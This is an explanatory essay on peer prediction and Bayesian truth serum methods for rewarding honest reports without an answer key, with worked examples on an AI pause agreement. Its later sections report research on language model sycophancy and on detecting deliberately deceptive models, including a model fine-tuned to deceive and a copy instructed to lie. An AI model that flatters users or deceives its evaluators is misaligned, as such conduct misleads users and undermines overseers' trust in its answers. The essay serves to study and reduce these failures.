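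If a writer has the signal "lowers" and expects the peer to be honest, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.664 × ln 0.664 + 0.336 × ln 0.336, and a lie has an expected score of 0.664 × ln 0.411 + 0.336 × ln 0.589. The table gives the results for both signals, calculated from unrounded probabilities.

| Writer's signal | Average score for honesty | Average score for lying |
|---|---|---|
| "Lowers" | −0.639 | −0.768 |
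| "Raises" | −0.677 | −0.810 |

Lying costs the writer about 0.13 either way, because the official then scores them on a forecast they don't believe.

Paying for agreement would also have worked in this example, since a writer with the signal "raises" expects 59 per cent of peers to say the same. But it fails if everyone starts out 80 per cent confident that the agreement lowers the risk. A writer who gets "raises" still expects a peer to say "lowers" with probability 0.567, so paying for agreement rewards a lie. Under the logarithmic rule, this writer's expected score is −0.684 for honesty and −0.771 for lying. Lying scores worse because the answer "lowers" implies a forecast of 0.757 that a peer will say "lowers", when the writer believes the probability is 0.567.

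Economists call a scoring method *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is each participant's best choice when the others are honest. Miller and colleagues prove that their method has this property as long as different signals lead to different forecasts about a peer. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change what they do.

The method can also reward effort. In the original example, if the other writers are honest, a writer who answers "lowers" without studying the question averages −0.716, while one who studies it and answers honestly averages −0.656. The difference is only 0.06, but the official can multiply all the scores by a constant without making lying attractive. If a writer would give up one point to avoid studying the question, multiplying by 17 is just enough to make studying worthwhile.

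These are all averages. An honest writer who says "lowers" receives −0.410 if the peer agrees and −1.090 if the peer does not, so a single score depends heavily on the peer. Burrell and Schoenebeck's requirement of measurement integrity is meant to rule out this dependence.

### When everyone gives the same answer

The proof assumes that the other writers are honest. Suppose instead that every writer says "lowers" regardless of their signal. The peer's answer is then always "lowers", so each writer scores ln 0.664, or about −0.410, which is much better than the −0.656 that honest writers average. A writer who says "raises" instead scores only ln 0.411, or −0.889, so nobody gains by switching. Always saying "lowers" is therefore an equilibrium too, and it scores higher than honesty and takes no work. Always saying "raises" is another equilibrium, with a score of −0.530.

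These are *uninformative equilibria*, in which the answers do not depend on anyone's signal. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls them the "Achilles heel" of peer prediction and cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings. The proof covers two participants and one question with two possible answers. It shows that every incentive-compatible method that collects only the answers has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty, whatever the scoring rule.

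Miller and colleagues knew that participants might collude. In one version of their scheme, the official charges each participant's payment to another participant. The payments then add up to zero, so the group as a whole can't gain by colluding. But honest participants also average zero, so they aren't compensated for the work of studying the question.

Researchers disagree about how often people find these equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues describe one experiment with compelling evidence that the problem matters, and another in which it did not seem to matter. Participants in the second experiment had many possible answers, which made it harder to settle on the same one. People could easily do so on a yes-or-no question about a pause agreement.

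### Scoring across many questions

One fix is to have the writers answer several questions, so the official can check whether two writers' answers match more often on the same question than across different questions. With only one question, the official can't tell whether they agree because they both studied it or because they both always say "lowers".

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, built a method on this idea for questions with two possible answers. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

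- The official picks a question that both participants answered, and pays one point if their answers match.
- The official then picks one other question that the first participant answered and a different one that the second answered, and deducts a point if those two answers match.

Suppose the writers assess a long series of proposals with the same probabilities as the original pause example. Two honest writers agree about the same proposal 63 per cent of the time. Their answers about different proposals match 50.5 per cent of the time, slightly more than half because "lowers" is a bit more common than "raises". Each writer therefore earns 0.125 points per question on average, the difference between the two rates. If both always say "lowers", their answers match on different proposals as well as on the same one, so the point each gains is cancelled by the point each loses. Tossing a coin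 also earns nothing on average.

This method also protects minority views. In the version of the example where everyone starts out 80 per cent confident that a proposal lowers the risk, a writer who gets "raises" expects only 43 per cent of peers to agree. But "raises" makes up 30 per cent of answers about other proposals, so saying it earns about 0.13 on average. Saying "lowers" loses about 0.13, because the writer expects 57 per cent of peers to say it about this proposal, compared with 70 per cent elsewhere.

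Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. They also show that if there is some chance, however small, that each question has a trusted participant who is honest and right more than half the time, then honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium. The official doesn't need to know who the trusted participants are.

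Honesty is harder to reward when a question has more than two possible answers. If graders mark essays from one to five, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a one knows that a colleague may well give it a two. Both can increase their scores by agreeing to report a one whenever they think the mark should be a one or a two. Shnayder and colleagues prove that graders can't gain from such agreements if learning one grader's honest mark makes every different honest mark less likely for the other. They checked this condition on 325,523 assessments by students in 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and for none with four or five.

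Their solution, called *Correlated Agreement*, counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A one and a two then count as a match, so the graders have no reason to merge them. No combination of strategies earns more than honesty, and ignoring one's signal earns zero. The official must either know which answers tend to occur together or estimate this from the answers themselves. The number of questions that guarantees a good estimate grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a ten-point scale would require many questions.

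### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a more general explanation of why these repairs work. They propose paying each participant for the *mutual information* between their answer and a peer's, which measures how much knowing one answer tells you about the other. The standard version for two answers *X* and *Y* is

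I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) × ln [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))],

where the sum runs over every pair of possible answers. P(*x*, *y*) is the chance of seeing that pair, and P(*x*) × P(*y*) is what the chance would be if the answers were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0.

In the original pause example, before reading anything, the official forecasts that a peer will say "lowers" with probability 0.55. Under the logarithmic rule, this forecast scores −0.688 on average. After the official reads an honest writer's answer, the average score rises to −0.656. This improvement of 0.032 equals the mutual information between two honest answers. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the average improvement always equals the mutual information under the logarithmic rule. A single pair of answers can be scored in a similar way,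 by taking the logarithm of the probability of the peer's answer given the writer's answer and subtracting the logarithm of its probability without the writer's answer. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) use this *pointwise* version to score written text in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't by itself remove the uninformative equilibrium. If the official kept using 0.55 and 0.664, writers who always said "lowers" would each earn ln 0.664 − ln 0.55, or about 0.188, which is far more than 0.032. So the official has to estimate the probabilities from the answers people actually give. Then, if everyone always says "lowers", the official can predict the next answer perfectly without reading any others, so each answer adds no information and earns nothing.

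Honesty earns the most because of a result called the *data processing inequality*. Let *X* be a writer's signal, let *Y* be the peer's answer, and let *M* be any rule that the writer uses to turn the signal into an answer, possibly with some randomness. Then

I(*M*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*).

Processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else. The writer doesn't see the peer's answer, so anything the writer's answer reveals about it has to come from the writer's signal. Lying, exaggerating and guessing are all ways of processing that signal, so none of them can add information.

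Suppose a writer who dislikes delivering bad news says "lowers" half the time when their signal is "raises". The official then can't tell whether "lowers" reflects the writer's signal or their reluctance. The mutual information between the writer's reports and an honest peer's falls from 0.032 to 0.011, so the writer loses about two-thirds of the payment.

This gives a stronger guarantee than the original method. Honest reporting earns a writer at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the others do, and one writer's distortion can never increase anyone else's expected payment. But if all the others always say "lowers", an honest writer also earns nothing, so honesty pays strictly more only if someone else is honest too. Consistently swapping the two words loses no information, so it pays as much as honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no incentive-compatible method that works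 without information about the participants' prior beliefs can always make honesty pay more than such relabelling.

When both writers are honest, the average payment in Dasgupta and Ghosh's method is half of a different measure of mutual information, which adds up the gaps between P(*x*, *y*) and P(*x*) × P(*y*) without taking logarithms. In the pause example, the four gaps are 0.0625 each, and half their sum is 0.125, the same as before. Measuring the standard kind of mutual information takes much more data, because a few pairs of answers aren't enough to tell how strongly the answers go together. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof for this setting assumes infinitely many questions.

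### Do the assumptions hold in philosophy?

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- *Common prior*: in the original method, the participants and the official start with the same probabilities and agree on how likely each signal is.
- *Informative signals*: studying a question gives participants evidence that is related to what their peers find, and different signals lead to different forecasts.
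- *No coordination*: participants choose their answers separately.
- *Similar questions*: in the methods that use many questions, participants can't tell the questions apart except by their signals.

The common prior is the least realistic of these assumptions for a question like the pause agreement. Suppose the official starts at 50/50, but one writer is already 90 per cent confident that the agreement lowers the risk. After studying the question, this writer gets the signal "raises". They become less confident but still expect a peer to say "lowers" with probability 0.66. An honest "raises" would commit them to the official's forecast of 0.411 for a peer saying "lowers", and would score −0.767 on average. A false "lowers" would score −0.641, so the method now rewards lying by almost the same margin as it was supposed to reward honesty.

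Miller and colleagues suggest asking participants for their starting beliefs, ideally before they see any evidence. This might work for a forecast about a treaty. For utilitarianism, a philosopher would have to say how likely a careful thinker is to find it convincing if it is true, and how likely if it is false. It is hard to see what anyone could base those numbers on. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the need to know the prior as a major obstacle even for ordinary reviews. They address it by having a language model make the forecasts, while the Bayesian truth serum asks participants to predict one another's answers.

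Using many questions also removes the need to assume a common prior. Kong and Schoenebeck let participants start with different beliefs from one another, as long as each participant starts with the same beliefs about every question. But this requires a supply of similar questions. Student essays on one assignment are similar enough, as are photographs that people label for a website. An official could perhaps collect a hundred arms-control proposals, but writers would see which involve nuclear weapons and which involve AI. If two writers both approve of every nuclear treaty and reject every AI treaty, they will agree more often on the same question than on different ones, and earn money without studying any of them. Philosophy has even fewer interchangeable questions. Free will and infinite ethics have little in common, and most philosophers already have a view on both.

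Philosophers' signals are probably informative in the sense the theory needs, because a philosopher who finds an objection convincing has some reason to expect that others will too. But philosophers also know a lot about what their colleagues think, which causes a problem. Miller and colleagues illustrate it with "Yes Men", employees who have their own opinion of a plan and also some idea of what the boss thinks. No scoring rule can extract only the employee's own opinion if the payment depends on predicting the boss. Similarly, a philosopher who rejects an argument but knows it is popular would be paid partly for reporting its popularity. One remedy is to ask several separate questions, such as how economists would see a proposal and how computer scientists would, so that participants have less outside knowledge to exploit.

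The official can make coordination harder by pairing writers at random and shuffling the questions. This is less reassuring when the writers are copies of the same language model, because the copies may give the same answers without communicating.

None of these assumptions requires the signals to point towards the truth. They do in the worked example, because it stipulates that "lowers" is the more common signal when the agreement lowers the risk. Dasgupta and Ghosh likewise assume that each question has a hidden correct answer, which people who make an effort find at least half of the time. The original method does not need this assumption. Miller and colleagues suggest that a website could define types of product purely by how people rate them, so that one type is "products that 70 per cent of raters like". An official could likewise define types of philosophical question by the share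 of careful readers who end up on each side. The method would still reward honesty even if most careful readers were wrong.

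## What does the Bayesian truth serum add, and has it worked with people?

Miller and colleagues' method requires the official to know the participants' starting beliefs. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a method that doesn't require this knowledge, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each participant gives an answer and predicts what share of the participants will give each answer. The *Bayesian truth serum* then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. It works with a single question and doesn't need an answer key.

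### The formula

A participant who gives answer *k* receives

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

where

- x̄ₖ is the share of participants who actually gave answer *k*;
- ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (multiply the *n* predictions together and take the *n*th root);
- yⱼ is this participant's own prediction for answer *j*, and the sum runs over all the possible answers;
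- α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

The first part, the *information score*, is positive when the participant's answer is more common than predicted. The other part, the *prediction score*, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 writers assess the pause agreement. They all predict that 20 of them will say it raises the risk, but 30 do. With α set to 1, the scores are as follows.

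| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Raises" | 30% | 20% | +0.405 | −0.028 | +0.377 |
| "Lowers" | 70% | 80% | −0.134 | −0.028 | −0.162 |

The 30 dissenters gain exactly what the other 70 writers lose. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the scores always add up to zero when α is 1. No scheme can therefore raise the group's total score.

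### Why honest people expect to be underestimated

Disagreeing with the majority isn't a reliable way to earn more under this method, because people don't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly common. Their best guide is their own opinion. People who loved a film, for example, usually give a higher estimate of its popularity than people who hated it. This is reasonable, because their own reaction is evidence of how others will react.

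In the version of the pause example where everyone starts out 80 per cent confident that the agreement lowers the risk, a writer whose signal is "raises" expects 43 per cent of the others to say "raises", while a writer whose signal is "lowers" expects 24 per cent to say it. The first writer therefore expects the group's combined prediction to fall between 24 and 43 per cent. They expect to be outvoted, but they also expect "raises" to be more common than the group predicts.

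If the group is very large and everyone else is honest, the dissenter's information score averages 0.14 for an honest answer and −0.28 for a lie. A writer with the signal "lowers" averages 0.04 for an honest answer and −0.23 for a lie. The official can score the answers without knowing that everyone started at 80 per cent.

But the writers have to start from the same beliefs. Suppose the dissenter thinks newspapers have exaggerated the opposition to a pause, so the group will predict 50 per cent for "raises" when the real share is 43. Saying "raises" would then score about ln(0.43/0.50), or −0.15, and saying "lowers" about +0.13, so the dissenter would do better by lying. Philosophers and policy analysts often believe that their colleagues misjudge how popular a view is, so this could easily happen with conceptual questions.

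### Small groups

The method also needs a large group, and how large depends on the participants' starting beliefs, which the official doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people, restated here for the pause memos. Three writers think there is a 70 per cent chance that the agreement lowers the risk. If it does, each writer has an 80 per cent chance of getting the signal "lowers". If it doesn't, the chance is 10 per cent. A writer who gets the signal "lowers" scores an average of −0.45 for telling the truth and +0.30 for lying.

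The formula rewards the lie because the official has too few answers to estimate a share. The small-group version compares one other writer's answer with that writer's prediction, and adds one imaginary answer of each kind so that no share is zero. The estimated share of "lowers" is therefore two-thirds if the other writer says "lowers", when they will have predicted 76 per cent, and a third if they say "raises", when they will have predicted 34 per cent. Either way, "lowers" looks less common than predicted.

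Witkowski and Parkes's *robust* version uses the same two reports but scores them differently:

- The official takes a colleague's prediction, for example that 34 per cent will say "lowers".
- If the writer answered "lowers", the official moves the prediction up, in this case to 68 per cent. If the writer answered "raises", the official moves it down by the same amount, to zero.
- The official scores the adjusted prediction against a third writer's answer, using a proper scoring rule based on squared errors.
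- The official also scores the writer's own prediction in the same way.

In the example, a writer with the signal "lowers" who knew the colleague's signal would put the chance at 66 per cent. Moving the prediction up brings it much closer to 66 per cent than moving it down, so the writer has an incentive to answer honestly. The adjusted prediction scores 0.79 on average for an honest answer and 0.66 for a lie.

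Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is the best choice in any group of three or more if the others are honest and everyone starts from the same beliefs. Their version handles only questions with two possible answers. Radanovic and Faltings extend the approach to questions with more than two in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*.

### Picking the surprisingly popular answer

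The truth serum determines what people are paid, but not which answer the official should believe. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two reports to choose an answer. Its *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if that answer loses the vote.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because it is a large and famous city in that state. The people who know the capital is Harrisburg say "no" and expect to be in the minority. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a large majority for "yes". The actual majority is smaller, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

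The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60 per cent of people would vote "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent would if it were. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between 60 and 90 per cent. If the actual "yes" vote is 60 per cent, it is lower than predicted, so the rule picks "no".

The researchers tested the rule on 490 questions with known answers. Participants judged statements about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and laypeople guessed the prices of twentieth-century artworks. The rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where participants also stated their confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

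The art study suggests how the surprisingly popular rule can help specialists. Professionals know that most artworks are cheap, so they hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. Shown a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. A majority vote counted the same background knowledge once for each voter. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

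The rule cut errors by 48 per cent on state capitals but by only 14 per cent on general knowledge. On 81 per cent of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a split between 40 and 60 per cent, which left the rule little room to overturn the majority.

The rule can also pick a wrong answer. Suppose 6 per cent of people believe a conspiracy theory and everyone predicts that 3 per cent do. The theory is then surprisingly popular, although its believers know nothing that others don't. In the pause example, the rule would choose "raises" because 30 per cent of writers said it and the group predicted 20. That would be the right choice if the dissenters understood something important about inspections, but not if they had all read the same misleading article.

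Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can only find the answer that best fits people's evidence, which may be incomplete or misleading. They still suggest using it for questions nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different public policy. The two-worlds argument makes some sense there, because experts might well vote differently if the policy would have failed. The argument is much harder to apply to utilitarianism, because if utilitarianism is true, it is presumably true in every possible world, and nobody can say how philosophers would have voted if it were false.

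### Does the truth serum make people more honest?

Researchers have mostly tested the truth serum on questions to which respondents already know their own answer. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about ten practices, ranging from selective reporting to fraud. The psychologists said whether they had ever done each one and estimated how many of their colleagues had. The researchers promised to donate to charity on each respondent's behalf, and told one group that the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum.

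This group admitted to more. In it, 1.7 per cent said they had falsified data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the control group, and 35 per cent said they had presented an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27 per cent. The effect was larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. The researchers could not check the answers because they had no record of what anyone had done. But psychologists have little reason to confess to fraud they didn't commit, so the extra admissions were probably honest.

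In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could detect false answers directly. People paid according to their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they were given an incentive to exaggerate. The serum worked better than having people swear an oath to tell the truth.

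Respondents to the psychologists' survey may have become more honest just because someone told them that a formula could detect lies, since hardly anyone would work out the formula for themselves. Weaver and Prelec's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Some of their participants received payments based on the truth serum without being told how it worked, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. They seem to have learned from the payments that exaggerating earned them less. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) also cites a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the serum improved honesty in online surveys.

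These results are good evidence that the truth serum can make people more honest about themselves, but they provide little evidence about its effect on accuracy on hard questions. People already know whether they have heard of a brand, so they only need to be honest about it.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* is meant to elicit accurate forecasts instead. Karger and colleagues designed it for forecasts that nobody can check in time, or at all. An organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

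For the pause agreement, an organiser could ask for the chance of a catastrophe without the agreement, and again assuming it takes effect immediately. Without the word "immediately", a forecaster who believes that pausing helps might still give a higher risk for worlds with a pause, because companies are more likely to agree to one if AI already looks dangerous. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about policies imposed at once, with everything else unchanged.

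As in the original peer prediction method, participants could also do well by all making the same lazy guess. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, the prize is large enough and careful researchers would all reach the same answer. The last condition is demanding for a question like the pause agreement. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore a discovery that they think the other group will miss. Their remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent.

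In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about things such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups:

- one group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, measured against what actually happened;
- another could win the same prizes for matching the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments;
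- a control group could win the prizes only by lottery.

The table shows the median error in each group relative to the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The groups rewarded by reciprocal scoring and for real accuracy did almost equally well, and both did better than the lottery control group. On a second measure, which also covered how well people judged their own uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding real accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61, where lower is better) but still better than the lottery.

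This is evidence that reciprocal scoring can improve accuracy, but the test was easier than the intended use. The organisers paid the superforecasters for being right about real events, so everyone else was trying to match forecasts from people with a financial reason to be accurate. On a question that will never be resolved, neither group can be paid for being right. The test also didn't measure honesty, and a forecaster who disagrees with the panel earns more by hiding the disagreement.

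In a second study, Karger and colleagues used the method as intended. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various government policies. The teams' estimates converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations stood up well in hindsight. However, the forecasters were paid to converge, so later research on the policies is better evidence of whether the recommendations were good. That research also had to estimate what would have happened without the policies.

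*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposed using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of risks to humanity's survival, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it later that year. The tournament's 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave their own probabilities and predicted those of other participants. After months of discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert at 6 per cent.

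A participant could have predicted both figures perfectly without knowing which was closer to the truth. Rewards for matching the superforecasters would have pushed forecasts towards 1 per cent, and rewards for matching the experts would have pushed them towards 6 per cent. On its long-range questions, the tournament could therefore show who was good at predicting other participants' forecasts, but not whether reciprocal scoring had made anyone more honest or accurate.

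### Surprisingly popular answers from language models

Language models can supply answers and predictions far more cheaply than people can. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule on five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model yes-or-no or true-or-false questions 25 times, and also asked it to predict how other language models would answer. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training.

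The rule did not consistently improve accuracy. On 100 factual questions, it changed each model's score by about two percentage points or less compared with a majority vote of that model's own answers. On the forecasting questions, every method did about as well as guessing. The models were much better at predicting one another's answers than at answering correctly.

On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was correct 80 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems, because the models' individual answers to these questions were right only 10 to 28 per cent of the time, so reversing almost any method would have helped.

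The surprisingly popular rule depends on a minority that knows the answer and expects to be outvoted, like the people who have heard of Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found such a minority among language models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from the rule. They assume that the answer options are shuffled and that, given the correct answer, the models' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the correct answer's lead is on average at least as large with a majority vote as with the surprisingly popular rule. The rule was designed to correct a shared bias towards one answer, and shuffling the options removes any bias towards a particular label. However, a larger average lead does not guarantee a higher chance of winning, and models often make the same mistakes, which conflicts with the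 assumption of independent errors.

### Training a model with the truth serum

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum as a reward to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's stated opinion about the answer. For each training question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The researchers scored each response against all 64, including itself, then trained the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones, without using any correct answers.

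The main test used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and 100 new questions. The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23 per cent of the questions before training and 4 per cent after. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Accuracy without an opinion fell by two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The training seems to have improved honesty by making the model stick to the answer it would have given without the user's opinion, rather than by adding knowledge.

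The results were much weaker for other models. Under the same ordinary prompt, sycophancy hardly changed in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. It fell by nine points in Microsoft's Phi-3, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

It is also unclear whether the truth serum worked for the reasons the theory gives. Rewarding the model for its predictions alone reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full score did, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on the answer. Witkowski and Parkes's robust version has the stronger guarantee, since it works in small groups, but it did not reduce sycophancy significantly. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that sycophancy falls because rarer answers earn a higher reward, which the robust version doesn't give them. They trained each configuration only once, so some of these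 differences may be due to chance.

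## Do these scores track quality when language models write the answers?

In the pause example, each writer chose between two words. Real memos run to ten pages and never match word for word, so the official can't count how often they agree. The truth serum would require every writer to forecast the text of everyone else's memo, which is also impractical. A language model can help because it can estimate how probable any piece of text is, given the text it has just read.

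### Peer prediction for written reviews

In 2024, Lu and colleagues used this ability to score reviews of scientific papers. Their method, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), shows a language model one person's review and calculates the probability the model then assigns to a second person's review of the same paper. This is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of that product. For models whose companies don't reveal these probabilities, Lu and colleagues split the second review into separate judgements and ask the model how strongly the first review supports or contradicts each one.

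Reviews can predict each other for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a similar writing style or the same phrases from the paper's abstract. To limit these "shortcuts", as Lu and colleagues call them, they have a model rewrite all the reviews in one standard format. In a second version, they also show the predicting model the abstract in advance, so a reviewer gains little by repeating it.

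They tested both versions on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference. Human reviews scored highest on average, followed by reviews from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. They expected this order but had no independent grades to confirm that it was right.

Xu and colleagues tested a related method called GEM, which measures how much seeing one review raises the log probability a model assigns to a second. They compared its scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation with these grades, which compares only the order of the reviews, was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for a version that accounts for the abstract, and 0.54 for GPT-4o acting as an AI judge. But unlike GEM, GPT-4o gave higher marks to reviews padded with meaningless sentences and rated fake reviews based only on a paper's abstract above real ones by people.

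Xu and colleagues then used GEM to compare language models as reviewers, and several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer. They suspected this was because the models listed strengths and weaknesses already stated in the papers, which human reviewers didn't bother to repeat. When they gave the predicting model a summary of these points in advance, the human reviewers scored highest. They also warned that if every reviewer used GPT-4o, the method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

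*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later compared scoring methods on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. AI judges had the highest correlation with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation, such as padding a text or exaggerating its claims. A new method that compares two texts statement by statement resisted manipulation best. All the methods compared need at least one other response to the same task.

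### How a weak model can score stronger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. The *participants* are the models that write answers, and the *expert* is a model that only makes predictions. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. The method has four steps:

- Choose one participant as the *source*, whose answer will receive the score, and another as the *target*.
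- Show the expert the source's answer and calculate the log probability it gives to the target's answer.
- Calculate the log probability of the target's answer again, without showing the expert the source's answer.
- Give the source the difference, log P(target | source) − log P(target).

They repeat this for every pair of participants, in both directions, and for every expert if there are several. A participant's final score is its average across the comparisons in which it is the source.

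Suppose the target's answer is 500 tokens long, and the expert gives each token a probability of 0.30 without the source's answer and 0.31 with it. The source then scores 500 × ln(0.31/0.30), or about 16.4. Tiny improvements in predicting each token therefore add up over a long text. The answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the participants' reasoning, which affected the scores much more than the final answers did.

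Before predicting, the expert also reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers. These examples show it how the target usually writes and how the two sets of answers tend to be related.

In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, though three seems obvious. People who know the answer is four can guess that many others will say three, but people who say three don't expect anyone to say four. Better-informed people can therefore predict less-informed people's answers more easily than less-informed people can predict theirs.

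Rewarding participants for their predictions would be easy to exploit, since they could predict honestly but answer the question at random. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by having the expert make the predictions from the participants' answers. However, participants who know about a common mistake then benefit only if their answers help the expert predict it. For example, a participant who writes just "four" may not help the expert predict an answer of three.

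### When participants start with different beliefs

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. In the first, they assume that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff.

The second theorem allows their starting beliefs to differ, as long as everyone's beliefs are independent draws from the same population. If there are enough participants and experts, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying when the others are honest. A lie that exploits one person's mistaken beliefs is unlikely to work on a large and varied group. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

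(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where

- I₀ is the most that one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's;
- L₀ is the most that two people's log probabilities for the same answer can differ;
- |A| is the number of possible answers;
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and nobody ever gives any of them a probability below 1 per cent, even after seeing someone else's answer. I₀ and L₀ can then each be as large as 4.6. To limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95 per cent certainty, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts. Written memos have far more possible answers, so they would require even more of both.

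The formula gives a number that is always enough, and far fewer may be enough in practice. But the official will probably have only a handful of memos, and the theorem guarantees little for so few.

### Detecting deceptive answers

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The questions came from standard tests with known answers, which the researchers used only to check the method's results.

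In one experiment, researchers set out to make Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful. They trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The participants were four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller.

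Peer prediction training recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost when it was trained to deceive. Training on an AI judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Peer prediction training made little difference to a Llama model that hadn't been trained to deceive. This suggests that the method restored the deceptive model's use of what it already knew, but did not teach it much.

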